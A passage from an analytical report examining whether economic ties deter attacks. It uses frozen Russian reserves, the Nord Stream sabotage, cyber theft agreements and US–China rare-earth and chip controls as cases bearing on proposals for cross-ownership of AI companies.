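### The December 2025 decisions and their aftermath

Until the end of 2025, all 27 EU governments had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, so a single government could have released the money. On 12 December 2025, the Council of the EU banned transfers under an emergency economic power that does not require unanimity. The ban lasts until the Council is satisfied that Russia has ended the war, that it has provided enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and that its actions no longer seriously threaten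 the EU's economy. The regulation describes the ban as temporary and reversible, and leaves ownership of the assets unchanged.

Some lawyers doubt that the EU had the power to do this. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the measure is really foreign policy, for which the EU needs unanimity, and that this legal weakness also threatens the assets' value as security for loans to Ukraine.

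The ban made it harder for America and Russia to decide between themselves what to do with the money. NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025) reports that the ban damaged Russia's hopes of recovering the funds under the original draft of an American-backed peace plan. That draft would have put $100 billion of the assets into rebuilding Ukraine under American leadership, with half the profits going to America. The remaining assets would have gone into a joint American-Russian investment fund, whose stated purpose was to give both countries a strong incentive not to return to conflict. The draft thus proposed cross-ownership as a way to keep the peace, three years after the threat to Russia's reserves had failed to prevent the invasion.

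On 18 December, EU leaders set aside the reparations loan and agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion that the EU would borrow itself. Ukraine will repay this money only after receiving reparations, and the European Council (2025) reserved the right to use the frozen assets for repayment.

Russia responded with legal action. In May 2026 a Moscow court ruled for the Russian central bank in its claim against Euroclear, and another rejected Euroclear's appeal in July. Euroclear does not recognise the courts' jurisdiction. In September the central bank challenged an EU regulation that stops it from recovering about €200 billion from Euroclear, according to Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026).

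In August, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked the European Commission to reconsider using the assets. But in November the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that adding them to negotiations over the next EU budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). The Commission proposed another €45 billion of ordinary borrowing instead. Leaders failed to agree on that too at a summit on 27 November and postponed the decision to mid-December (Eyal, 2026, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*).

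### Control of foreign subsidiaries

Germany took control of Russian companies before Russia did the same to German ones. In April 2022 it appointed its energy regulator as trustee, to run Gazprom Germania in place of its owner. The company traded gas and owned Germany's largest gas storage site. That November the government cut Gazprom's capital in the company to zero and put in its own, so Gazprom lost ownership as well as control. In September 2022 Germany also put Rosneft Deutschland, which owned shares in three refineries, under a trustee. It repeatedly renewed that trusteeship but left Rosneft as the owner.

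In April 2023 President Putin signed a decree that allowed Russia to put foreign companies' property under "temporary management". His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the aim was to build a fund Russia could use to respond to the expropriation of its assets abroad. The Russian property agency said the owners kept their title and lost only the right to make decisions.

| Owner | Business | Loss of control | What happened to ownership |
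| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gazprom | Gazprom Germania | April 2022 | Germany took it in November 2022 |
| Rosneft | Rosneft Deutschland | September 2022 | Rosneft kept its title under the trusteeship |
| Fortum (Finland) | Power plants in Russia | April 2023 | Fortum kept its title but wrote off the business |
| Uniper (Germany) | 84 percent of the power company Unipro | April 2023 | Uniper kept its title but wrote off nearly all the value |
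| Danone (France) | Dairy company | July 2023 | Danone sold to a Russian buyer in May 2024 |
| Carlsberg (Denmark) | The brewer Baltika | July 2023 | Carlsberg sold to a Russian buyer in December 2024 |

Danone and Carlsberg were already trying to leave when Russia took over their businesses. Carlsberg had signed a sale agreement only weeks earlier. When Carlsberg eventually sold its business, the deal also settled its legal disputes with Baltika and gave Carlsberg Baltika's shares in breweries in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. Like the owners of the Nobel trust, each side traded holdings it could not use for ones it could.

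Companies that kept control of their Russian subsidiaries still found it hard to take money out. Russia required many of them to get permission before paying dividends to owners in "unfriendly" countries, or to pay the money into restricted accounts. From October 2024, foreign owners who wanted to leave had to sell for at least 60 percent below market value, and the state required a contribution of 35 percent of market value. A business worth $100 million could sell for no more than $40 million, so a seller that paid the $35 million contribution kept at most $5 million.

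The Financial Times examined the accounts of 600 European companies in August 2023 and found at least €100 billion of losses from their Russian operations. Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion that year. BP announced three days after the invasion that it would give up its Rosneft stake, and took a charge of about $25 billion. These figures are accounting losses, which include currency effects and are not the same as what Russia gained. BP, Shell and TotalEnergies accounted for about €41 billion of the European total, but high oil and gas prices brought them much larger profits over the same period. An investor can therefore lose a stake in a conflict and still profit overall.

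Uniper's Russian power plants were a smaller problem for it than the Russian gas it had contracted to buy and resell. When Gazprom stopped delivering, Uniper had to buy replacement gas at far higher prices. It lost about €19 billion in 2022, and the German government had to nationalise it. In 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded Uniper more than €13 billion from Gazprom, though Uniper had little prospect of collecting it all.

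### Property as a bargaining chip

Most owners of cross-border stakes kept their legal title for years, so a conflict does not simply erase such stakes. But the owners lost the use of their property and much or all of its income. In the terms of Bostrom's proposal, they lost both control rights and cash-flow rights, and kept a claim whose value depended on a future settlement.

Both sides also used the other's assets to compensate their own investors. In January 2025 a Russian court ordered the Russian subsidiary of the Austrian bank Raiffeisen to pay about €2 billion to Rasperia, a Russian company whose shares in the Austrian builder Strabag the EU had frozen. Raiffeisen paid, although it had not imposed the freeze. A few months later, Reuters reported that Euroclear would take €3 billion from cash belonging to sanctioned Russian investors to repay Western clients whose money Russia had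 seized.

Elvira Nabiullina, the governor of Russia's central bank, said in November 2026 that Russian investors had recovered most of their assets frozen abroad, partly through substitute bonds, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). Issuers offer these bonds in Russia in exchange for ones on which foreign depositories cannot pay. The central bank's own reserves remain frozen. As an official, Nabiullina had a reason to present the recovery favourably, but if she is right, the Russians best placed to complain about the freeze now have less reason to do so.

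The property each side held in the other's territory did restrain some retaliation. Belgium's fear of Russian claims helped stop the EU from lending Russia's frozen reserves to Ukraine, and Euroclear's clients had billions of euros in Russia that a court could seize. Western companies' assets in Russia may also have discouraged outright confiscation. But these holdings didn't prevent the original freeze, the use of interest on the reserves, or Germany's takeover of Gazprom Germania. Holding each other's property seems to have limited how far the two sides went after the war began, but supporters of cross-ownership among AI companies would want it to do more than that.

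### When the threat of losing a stake deters

A stake that the other side will take after an attack can deter the attack only if the owner expects to lose it and cares about the loss. It must also expect to keep the stake if it holds back. Suppose the stake is worth *S*, and the owner thinks it will lose it with probability *p* if it attacks and *q* if it does not. If *m* is how much the people making the decision mind each dollar lost, compared with a dollar gained from attacking, the stake adds

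*m* × (*p* − *q*) × *S*

to the cost of attacking.

In an illustration with invented probabilities, Russia's leaders see a 20 percent chance of a freeze on their $300 billion in reserves if they invade, and no chance otherwise. If they mind the loss in full, the reserves add $60 billion to the expected cost of war. If they are also certain that an invasion would bring a freeze, the reserves add $300 billion. If they are certain but mind the loss only half as much, because the money is savings they do not need soon, the reserves add $150 billion.

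Once the reserves were frozen, the threat of freezing them could no longer deter Russia. If Russia had given up all hope of recovering them, *p* and *q* would both be 1 and the reserves would give it no reason to stop fighting. But if it saw a 40 percent chance of recovering the money by making peace and a 10 percent chance while it fought on, the reserves would still give it an incentive worth $90 billion to make peace.

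The December 2025 regulation gives Russia less chance of recovering the money while the war continues, because one friendly EU government can no longer veto the next renewal. But its demand for reparations also makes peace less rewarding. The World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion as of the end of 2024, more than twice the roughly $240 billion of reserves held in the EU. If Russia had to pay most of that bill, it would get little or nothing back overall. Any reserves used to pay for Ukraine's reconstruction cannot also be returned to Russia as a reward for making peace.

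Russia lost the use of its German and French bonds only because governments froze them; the invasion itself did not destroy the bonds' value. The case is therefore weak evidence about the loss a saboteur would automatically suffer on shares in its victim.

Freezing assets too early would remove the deterrent. If America froze China's shares in an AI company at the start of a crisis, Chinese leaders who never expected to recover them would lose nothing more if the company failed, and might even attack sooner. To keep the deterrent, America would have to leave the shares alone while relations were at their worst, when politicians would be under the most pressure to freeze them.

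Warning the owner in advance also has a drawback, because it may give the owner time to sell. Between March and May 2018, as America tightened sanctions, Russia cut its recorded holdings of Treasuries from $96 billion to $15 billion. A government that fears losing its shares could likewise try to sell them first.

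## The Nord Stream explosions and sabotage that can be denied

On 26 September 2022, explosions in the Baltic Sea wrecked three of the four lines of Nord Stream 1 and Nord Stream 2, the gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. Russian and West European companies owned Nord Stream 1 together, so the attack tests whether joint ownership deters someone outside the partnership. German prosecutors took nearly four years to charge anyone. That delay matters for any economic tie that costs an attacker money only after the victim knows who attacked.

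### The owners and their idle pipelines

Gazprom held 51 percent of the company that ran Nord Stream 1. Two German energy companies, Wintershall Dea and E.ON, held 15.5 percent each, while Gasunie of the Netherlands and Engie of France held 9 percent each. Gazprom alone owned the Nord Stream 2 company, although five West European firms helped finance it.

Nord Stream 1 had carried about half of the gas Germany needed each year, according to *StB 60/25* (2025), a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). But neither it nor Nord Stream 2 was delivering gas when the bombs went off. Germany had suspended the approval of Nord Stream 2 shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the flow through Nord Stream 1 had stopped at the end of August. The court attributes that stoppage to maintenance, but ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial* (2026) says Moscow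 cut off supplies. If it did, the majority owner gave up its own income from the pipeline, and its four partners could do nothing about it.

### What prosecutors allege and what remains unproved

German prosecutors charged Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, on 1 July 2026. They allege that he and six accomplices sailed from Germany on a chartered yacht, the Andromeda, and fixed explosives with timers to the pipelines near the Danish island of Bornholm. They also say that Ukrainian state authorities ordered the attack to end the gas supply for good and deprive Russia of money for the war (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). Kuznietsov denies involvement.

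Ukraine also denies involvement in the explosions. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in August that his country had "never officially taken part" in any such operation (Crellin, 2026, *Zelenskyy repeats Ukraine not behind Nord Stream attack*). Ukraine's prosecutor general had already proposed a joint investigation with Germany (Taha, 2026, *Ukraine denies involvement in Nord Stream blasts*).

Investigators have established that somebody attached explosives to the outside of the pipes, but no court has yet decided who. When the BGH kept Kuznietsov in custody in December 2025, it applied the standard of strong suspicion, which is lower than proof. The court considered it highly probable that he had helped to carry out the attack and that a foreign state had directed it. It inferred the state's role from the team's expertise, military explosives and false identity papers, and from the political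 purpose of stopping Russian gas.

The suspect's lawyers disputed the suspicion against him, but also argued that the attack was obviously an act of state, which would give him immunity. The judges replied that this immunity does not cover covert violence that infringes another country's sovereignty. They also did not accept that the pipelines were a legitimate target in Ukraine's war with Russia. The pipelines served civilians, whoever owned them, and in the court's view that does not change if an enemy spends the revenue on its army.

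The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. A defence lawyer told the court that Russia had used the pipelines as a "weapon", according to AFP's *Trial defence says Russia used Nord Stream pipelines as 'weapon'* (2026). The defence also says that no direct evidence connects Kuznietsov to the yacht or the explosions, the Ukrainian news site h.ua reports. On 27 October the judges refused to end the trial. By early December they had held nearly a third of the hearings planned through June 2027 and had set no date for a verdict, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

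A conviction might still leave open who gave the order. DW's *Germany* (2026) quotes a German criminal lawyer, Jens Ferner, who doubts that the courts can settle this without full access to intelligence. It also mentions speculation that Russia staged the attack to divide Ukraine from its allies and escape lawsuits over the pipelines. The public evidence so far points against this. If the speculation were right, Russia would have blown up the property of its own company, Gazprom, when the pipelines were earning nothing and so there was little income to lose.

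### Outsiders with nothing to lose

If the prosecutors are right, the attackers came from Ukraine, which owned no part of Nord Stream and objected to its purpose. Shared ownership gave Gazprom and its partners, but not Ukraine, a reason to protect the pipelines. The income that gave the owners a common interest was also part of the alleged motive for the attack.

The attackers may have given little thought to the West European shareholders' losses. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) thought it possible that they did not want to harm Germany and merely accepted that they would. In that case, German co-ownership would have protected the pipelines only if the attackers had cared what Germany thought and had expected it to find out who was responsible.

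Russia kept sending gas to Europe by pipeline through Ukraine until the end of 2024, nearly three years into the war, under a contract that paid Ukraine for the transit. Both countries earned money from the route, and neither destroyed it. Ukraine also had another reason for restraint, because it needed the goodwill of neighbouring countries that relied on the gas. Even so, the contrast with Nord Stream fits the theory that a state is more likely to spare an asset that earns it money.

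A data centre owned jointly by American and Chinese companies would face a similar danger from a third country, which might fear the two powers' combined lead in AI more than it feared either power alone. An attack on the data centre would set both powers back. It might also turn them against each other, since each would have to consider whether the other was responsible. The owners could offer shares to more countries, but they could not give a large stake to everyone with a motive to attack.

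### Losses that do not depend on blame

A shareholder that sabotages a rival loses money even if nobody identifies it, and an example shows how much difference this can make.

Suppose a state expects to gain $15 billion by sabotaging a rival's AI project, and the rival has a 20 percent chance of identifying it. If the two countries only trade, the victim can respond by cutting off trade worth $30 billion to the attacker. The attacker's expected loss is

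0.2 × $30 billion = $6 billion,

so it comes out $9 billion ahead. If it instead owns $50 billion of shares in the project and the sabotage takes 60 percent off their price, it loses $30 billion with certainty. The attack then costs it $15 billion more than it gains.

The threat of losing trade would by itself cancel out the profit from this attack only if the victim had a 50% chance of identifying the attacker, or if the trade at stake were worth $75 billion. This assumes that the victim always retaliates once it identifies the attacker. If it would retaliate only half the time, the expected loss in the first case falls to $3 billion.

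Nord Stream gives reasons to doubt that retaliation will follow sabotage. Italian police arrested Kuznietsov, a Ukrainian suspect, in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions. A Polish court refused to hand over a second Ukrainian suspect, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that extraditing him would not be in Poland's interest. *Ukrainian man arrested over 2022 Nord Stream pipeline explosions* (Grieshaber, 2026) reports that Croatian police arrested this second suspect in August 2026.

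Ukraine also depended heavily on Germany, one of its largest suppliers of military aid. If Ukrainian officials did order the attack, they risked losing that aid, but only if Germany blamed them. German prosecutors did so in July 2026, when Germany was still among Ukraine's biggest military backers. Zelenskyy's remark in August that Ukraine must not lose its partners' trust suggests that the risk was real. But the risk came late, and by then Germany had its own reasons for wanting Ukraine to hold out against Russia.

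Trade ties and ownership ties differ less sharply than the example suggests. If a chipmaker's home country wrecks a customer's data centre, that country loses orders even if nobody suspects it of the attack. Equity losses can also be slow to appear. A missile strike moves the share price within minutes, but a victim may take months to discover that a hacker has spoiled a training run, and may then keep the damage secret from investors.

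### Selling before the attack

A shareholder that plans an attack can sell shares first. In the example, suppose the attacker sells $40 billion of its $50 billion stake, and its selling lowers the price it receives by an average of 3 percent, which costs it $1.2 billion. The sabotage then reduces the value of its remaining $10 billion of shares by $6 billion. Its total loss of $7.2 billion is less than the $15 billion it expects to gain, so the stake no longer deters it.

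However, the sale may help identify the attacker. Suppose the attacker also has the $30 billion of trade to lose, and that a large sale shortly before the attack raises the chance of identification from 20 to 60 percent. The expected loss of trade rises from $6 billion to $18 billion, bringing the total cost to $25.2 billion, and the attack is no longer profitable. Equity and trade may therefore deter sabotage better together than separately, because an attacker that sells its shares to avoid a loss becomes easier to punish through trade.

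An attacker could also keep its shares and hedge, for example by buying put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. It would profit from the victim's failure if it bought enough of them. It could hide the purchases by spreading them among intermediaries, but the market in options on a single company may be too small to cover a stake of tens of billions.

Investigators would look for such trades, but the trades are weak evidence of guilt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials examined unusual purchases of put options on the two airlines whose planes were hijacked. The 9/11 Commission found that a single American institution with no connection to al-Qaeda had bought 95 percent of the suspicious United Airlines options on one day, as part of an ordinary trading strategy. A state that sold its AI shares before an attack could likewise say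 it thought they were overpriced. Many investors would be selling for that reason at any time, so the jump to 60 percent in the example may be too large.

### Entanglement in cyberspace

The political scientist Joseph Nye considered these problems in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, an article in the winter 2016–17 issue of *International Security*. He described four ways to dissuade a cyberattack: the threat of punishment, good defences, norms against certain attacks, and what he called entanglement, meaning ties that make a successful attack harm the attacker as well as the victim. China, for instance, relies on the American economy, so it would suffer economically if it crippled America's electricity grid.

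Nye argued that economic interdependence can deter an attacker even if the victim has poor defences and never retaliates. Attribution then matters much less. But the effect depends on how much the attacker has to lose, and he expected it to be weak for a country as isolated as North Korea.

His argument works best for attacks that would damage a whole economy. Sabotage of one AI laboratory would barely affect trade between America and China, and if the laboratory's customers moved to a Chinese competitor, China might gain. Unlike general trade, a shareholding in the laboratory would make the attacker lose money if that particular laboratory were damaged.

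Chinese hacking of American infrastructure is consistent with Nye's account but hardly proves it. In February 2024, American security agencies and their foreign partners warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had got into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied any involvement. If the agencies were right, trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year had not stopped China from preparing sabotage. The trade may have helped deter China from carrying it out, but so may the fear of American retaliation.

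### Theft that leaves the victim's asset intact

Much of what governments call cyberattack is theft, which a stake does less to deter. A spy who copies a company's AI model leaves the original in place. The company may later lose sales to a cheaper copy, but its data centres still run and its shares may not fall at all. By the earlier formula, a thief that gains $20 billion and costs the victim $5 billion would need to own 80 percent of the victim before theft stopped paying, even if it cared only about its own income.

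The best-known attempt to restrain theft relied on trade and on identifying culprits. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. America had laid the groundwork by charging five Chinese military officers in May 2014 with hacking American companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, American officials also let it be known that they were considering sanctions.

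FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply since the middle of 2014. The agreement seemed to work at first, but the fall had begun more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and the public exposure of Chinese hacking had contributed. Some groups may simply have become better at avoiding notice.

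The improvement did not last. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and in December prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against technology companies that they said had continued into 2018. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to gain from keeping the agreement because America had already imposed tariffs on about half of its imports from China.

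The agreement is modest evidence that the threat of lost trade can reduce covert theft for a time, when the victim can name the thief. It is not evidence about sabotage, which it did not cover. But theft and sabotage are connected, because a hacker who has broken into a laboratory to copy its model may also be able to damage it. A government that tolerates theft by its rivals because its companies survive it may be leaving those rivals the access they need for an attack.

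### If expert attacks become cheap

AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws could make expert cyberattacks much cheaper and harder to attribute. The German judges could treat the Nord Stream team's expertise as a sign that a state was behind it, because few private groups had the necessary training. Investigators of cyberattacks have often reasoned the same way. If anyone with a capable model could carry out an expert attack, the quality of the work would be much weaker evidence of who did it. If the chance of identification in the earlier example fell from 20 to 5 percent, the expected loss of trade would fall from $6 billion to $1.5 billion, while the shareholder would still lose $30 billion.

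That is an argument for relying on equity more than trade, but only against attackers that own shares. Lower costs would also let small states, criminal groups and lone hackers attempt sabotage, and hardly any of them would hold shares in an AI company. Some could work for a state that does, and a government with a large stake would still lose money if it hired them. But a government that had quietly sold its shares first could hire them and let them take the blame.

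## Rare earths and advanced chips

Supplies tie the American and Chinese AI industries together more closely than shareholdings do. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and data centres. America and its allies control the design of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2025 each side cut off some of what the other needed, and that autumn they agreed a truce that was still holding in late November 2026.

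### What each side needs

According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the magnets, up from about half in 2005. Data centres use these magnets in fans, pumps and hard disks. China also produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Chinese companies are leading makers of the optical parts that link servers.

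A shortage of magnets would slow the building of new data centres, but the chips already installed would keep running. Carmakers would suffer first.

China's dependence on foreign chip technology affects AI more directly. The American company Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, sell much of the software for designing chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Chinese companies have partly got around these limits. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

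Both countries rely on Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. China buys large numbers of less advanced chips from the island, but American rules stop TSMC from making the best AI chips for Chinese customers.

### Hubs that a state can close

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn such a position into power. Economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because companies save money by using the supplier or service that everyone else uses. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to exercise that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut a rival off from it (the chokepoint effect).

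Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. America and its European allies could obtain SWIFT's data and exclude a country's banks from the service. On the internet, America could only gather information, because it had no institutions that could order companies to cut off other states.

Farrell and Newman disputed the view, held by Nye among others, that entanglement discourages attacks. They expected the hubs and the imbalance of power to last. Their argument excludes commodities with many sellers, which helps explain why China's power lies more in refining and magnets than in mining.

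America uses chips as a chokepoint when it forbids foreign companies to sell China advanced chips made with American technology. China's rare-earth rules of October 2025 similarly required licences for goods made abroad that contained Chinese material. Licensing also lets a government monitor who buys its exports and how they are used. Under China's graphite rules, for example, officials examine who the American user is and what the graphite is for.

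*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The $100 dispute from Gartzke and his co-authors, in which an evenly matched war costs each side $20, shows how this reverses the commercial-peace argument. Suppose war would also interrupt trade between the two states, costing A $25 and B only $5. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 − 25 = $5 to A and 50 − 20 − 5 = $25 to B, so A would accept any share of at least $5 and B would concede up to $75. If they settle in the middle, A gets $40, compared with $50 if no trade were at stake.

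War has become less attractive to both sides, as commercial peace theory predicts, but B gets a better bargain because A needs the trade more. Ignoring its earnings from the trade, A would pay up to $10 for a second supplier that reduced A's loss to $5.

Copeland's point that a state may attack when it expects to lose a vital supply also applies here. According to *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), a Guardian column, America's decision to stop selling scrap steel and oil to Japan probably contributed to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

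A government that withholds chips to slow a rival's AI training runs can openly and legally achieve much of what a hacker would attempt through sabotage.

### From tariffs to a truce

America widened its chip controls in December 2024, and China retaliated against American buyers of three metals. ORF America's *China’s Critical Mineral Export Controls* gives the dates of the Chinese measures up to April 2025. The main steps on each side were:

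| Date | America | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Widened its chip controls | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America |
| February and March 2025 | Imposed a 20 percent tariff in two steps | Imposed tariffs and controlled five more minerals, including tungsten |
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs to 145 percent and restricted Nvidia's H20 chip | Raised tariffs to 125 percent and required licences for seven rare earths |
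| May 2025 | Cut tariffs to 30 percent, then halted sales of chip-design software | Cut tariffs to 10 percent but was slow to license rare earths |
| June and July 2025 | Allowed the software sales again and promised licences for the H20 | Agreed to resume rare-earth exports |
| September and October 2025 | Extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then threatened an extra 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software | Added five rare earths and announced licences for foreign goods containing Chinese material |
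| 30 October 2025 | Halved a 20 percent tariff and suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspended the October controls and the ban on the three metals for a year, and promised to buy soybeans |

The rare-earth licences cut exports sharply in April and May, within weeks of their introduction, and some carmakers in America, Europe and elsewhere reduced production or closed factories for a time. The October rules threatened far more disruption. The IEA estimates that, if fully implemented, they would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk outside China, with direct losses of more than $1.5 trillion each for America and Europe. The estimate is based on the value of the goods that need the materials, so stocks and licences would reduce the actual loss.

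Each side mostly gave up its newest measures and kept its older ones. America still withheld the best chips and the machines for making them. China kept the April licensing system and, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), still bans exports to American military users.

The truce has survived several provocations. In June 2026 China put ten American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). In November the two governments extended the truce only until 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the measures China agreed to keep suspended, including a 24 percent tariff, port fees and some mineral controls.

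On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule further restricting Chinese access to advanced chips took effect. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Five days later it extended its pause of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

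### Why both sides stepped back

Xu, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *Managing Sino-American interdependence* (Xu, 2026) that neither China nor the United States can cripple the other without harming its own firms, consumers and markets, a deterrent he calls "mutually assured economic pain". He thinks Russia's gas trade with Europe failed to keep the peace because the dependence was lopsided, confined to one sector and easy to weaponise.

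The events of 2025 partly support him. America allowed software sales again after carmakers ran short of magnets, and in October each side dropped its largest threat within three weeks. But both governments also wanted relief from tariffs that were hurting American shops and Chinese factories, so they might have made a deal even without the rare earths. The supplies that matter most for AI come from a few companies in a few places, so they look more like Russian gas than Xu's broad and balanced trade.

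By late 2026 China had other reasons for patience. Xi faces a Communist Party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with America until then, according to The Straits Times. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think China gains by keeping the talks going. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser, told the New York Times that China would like to prolong "this fragile stability" for as long as it can, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026). A government buying time to replace American chips would behave the same way as one that fears economic pain.

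China's leverage did not deter the November rule, which tightened America's chip controls when China's pause on the metals ban had only days left. America may have judged that China would not retaliate, and so far China has not. Mutual vulnerability therefore probably explains the retreat from the largest threats in 2025 better than it explains the calm a year later.

China has also been careful to keep some leverage. Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises "step by step". The shipments it still withholds serve as a hostage in case America imposes new controls.

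The truce is only indirect evidence about sabotage. Its published terms cover tariffs, export controls, shipping and farm goods, but do not limit cyberattacks or preparations for them.

### Taiwan's factories as a shield

Many Taiwanese and American commentators call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. China would lose chips its industries need if it invaded, because an invasion would probably stop the factories. America would lose even more, so it would have a strong reason to defend the island.

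American export controls have weakened the first part of this argument. China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC's most advanced factories if it cannot buy the AI chips they make. It might even come out ahead in the AI race. Suppose a war stopped the factories and cost America's AI industry $300 billion and China's $100 billion. If China cared only about its own income, it would lose $100 billion. If it also counted each dollar America lost as a gain of 50 cents (*r* = 0.5 in the earlier calculations), it would come out ahead by 0.5 × 300 − 100 = $50 billion. In that case the factories would give China a reason to attack instead of deterring it, though the other losses from a war would be vastly greater.

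Some people think China might invade Taiwan to take its chip factories. Chen Wenling, a Chinese government-affiliated economist, said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. Norman Angell's argument that conquest doesn't pay applies well here, because the factories would soon stop without foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and engineers. In 2021 two US-based scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. China could then no longer gain the factories by invading, but this would deter it only if it wanted them more than the island.

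China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and the claim is still Xi's priority. At Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan, and Trump said America does not support its independence, according to Xinhua's account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). A government that sees the island as its own territory may accept a very large economic loss to gain it.

TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and announced in 2025 that it would raise its planned investment there to $165 billion. As these plants grow, America will lose less if the Taiwanese factories stop, and it may become less willing to fight for them. Partly for this reason, Taiwan rejected a proposal by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, to split production equally between the two countries. An attack on Taiwan would also do less damage to American AI, so China would have less to gain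 from one. The new plants may therefore help deter sabotage of AI, even if they leave Taiwan less secure.

### Finding another supplier

Japan has had the longest to adapt to a cutoff. According to CFR's *U.S. Critical Minerals Dilemma*, China stopped certain mineral exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands. The Japanese government then worked with industry to use less of the materials, and the IEA reports that this left total demand for rare earths 30 percent below its 2010 level. Japan had reduced its dependence on China but not ended it when China again tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026.

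By 2035, existing mines and plants outside China, including their planned expansions, would supply about half of the mined rare earths that other countries need for magnets, a quarter of the refined material and well under a fifth of the magnets. Other projects that companies have announced outside China would raise the refining share to about two-thirds, according to Pitts in the mining publication Skillings. Even a company with the money to build may wait years for specialised equipment, because few firms outside China make it.

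Money is a smaller obstacle than these delays suggest. The IEA puts the investment needed at about $60 billion over ten years, less than 1 percent of the value of the production that China's October rules would threaten in a single year. A stockpile covering a year of exposed imports would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. In early 2026 America announced a $12 billion plan to stockpile critical minerals, according to Industrial Info's *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026). Its defence department has also agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company.

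China's export controls help fund its competitors by raising prices abroad. In early 2026, gallium and two heavy rare earths cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. These prices make a new refinery look profitable, but investors face the risk that China will relax its controls and prices will collapse before the refinery opens. China has also threatened to punish countries that try to depend on it less.

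Chinese substitution for foreign chips is harder to measure. Jeffrey Kessler, an American commerce official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of a type of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. The Institute for Progress forecast implies that China still needed foreign chips for a large part of its advanced compute.

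Each government is trying to depend less on the other while keeping the other dependent on it. In 2020 Xi called for making foreign production chains more dependent on China as "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability". *Chained to China* (2025), a report by USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes chokepoints as an explicit Chinese policy goal. America is organising friendly countries into a supply group called Pax Silica and has warned members against joining rival projects, according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026).

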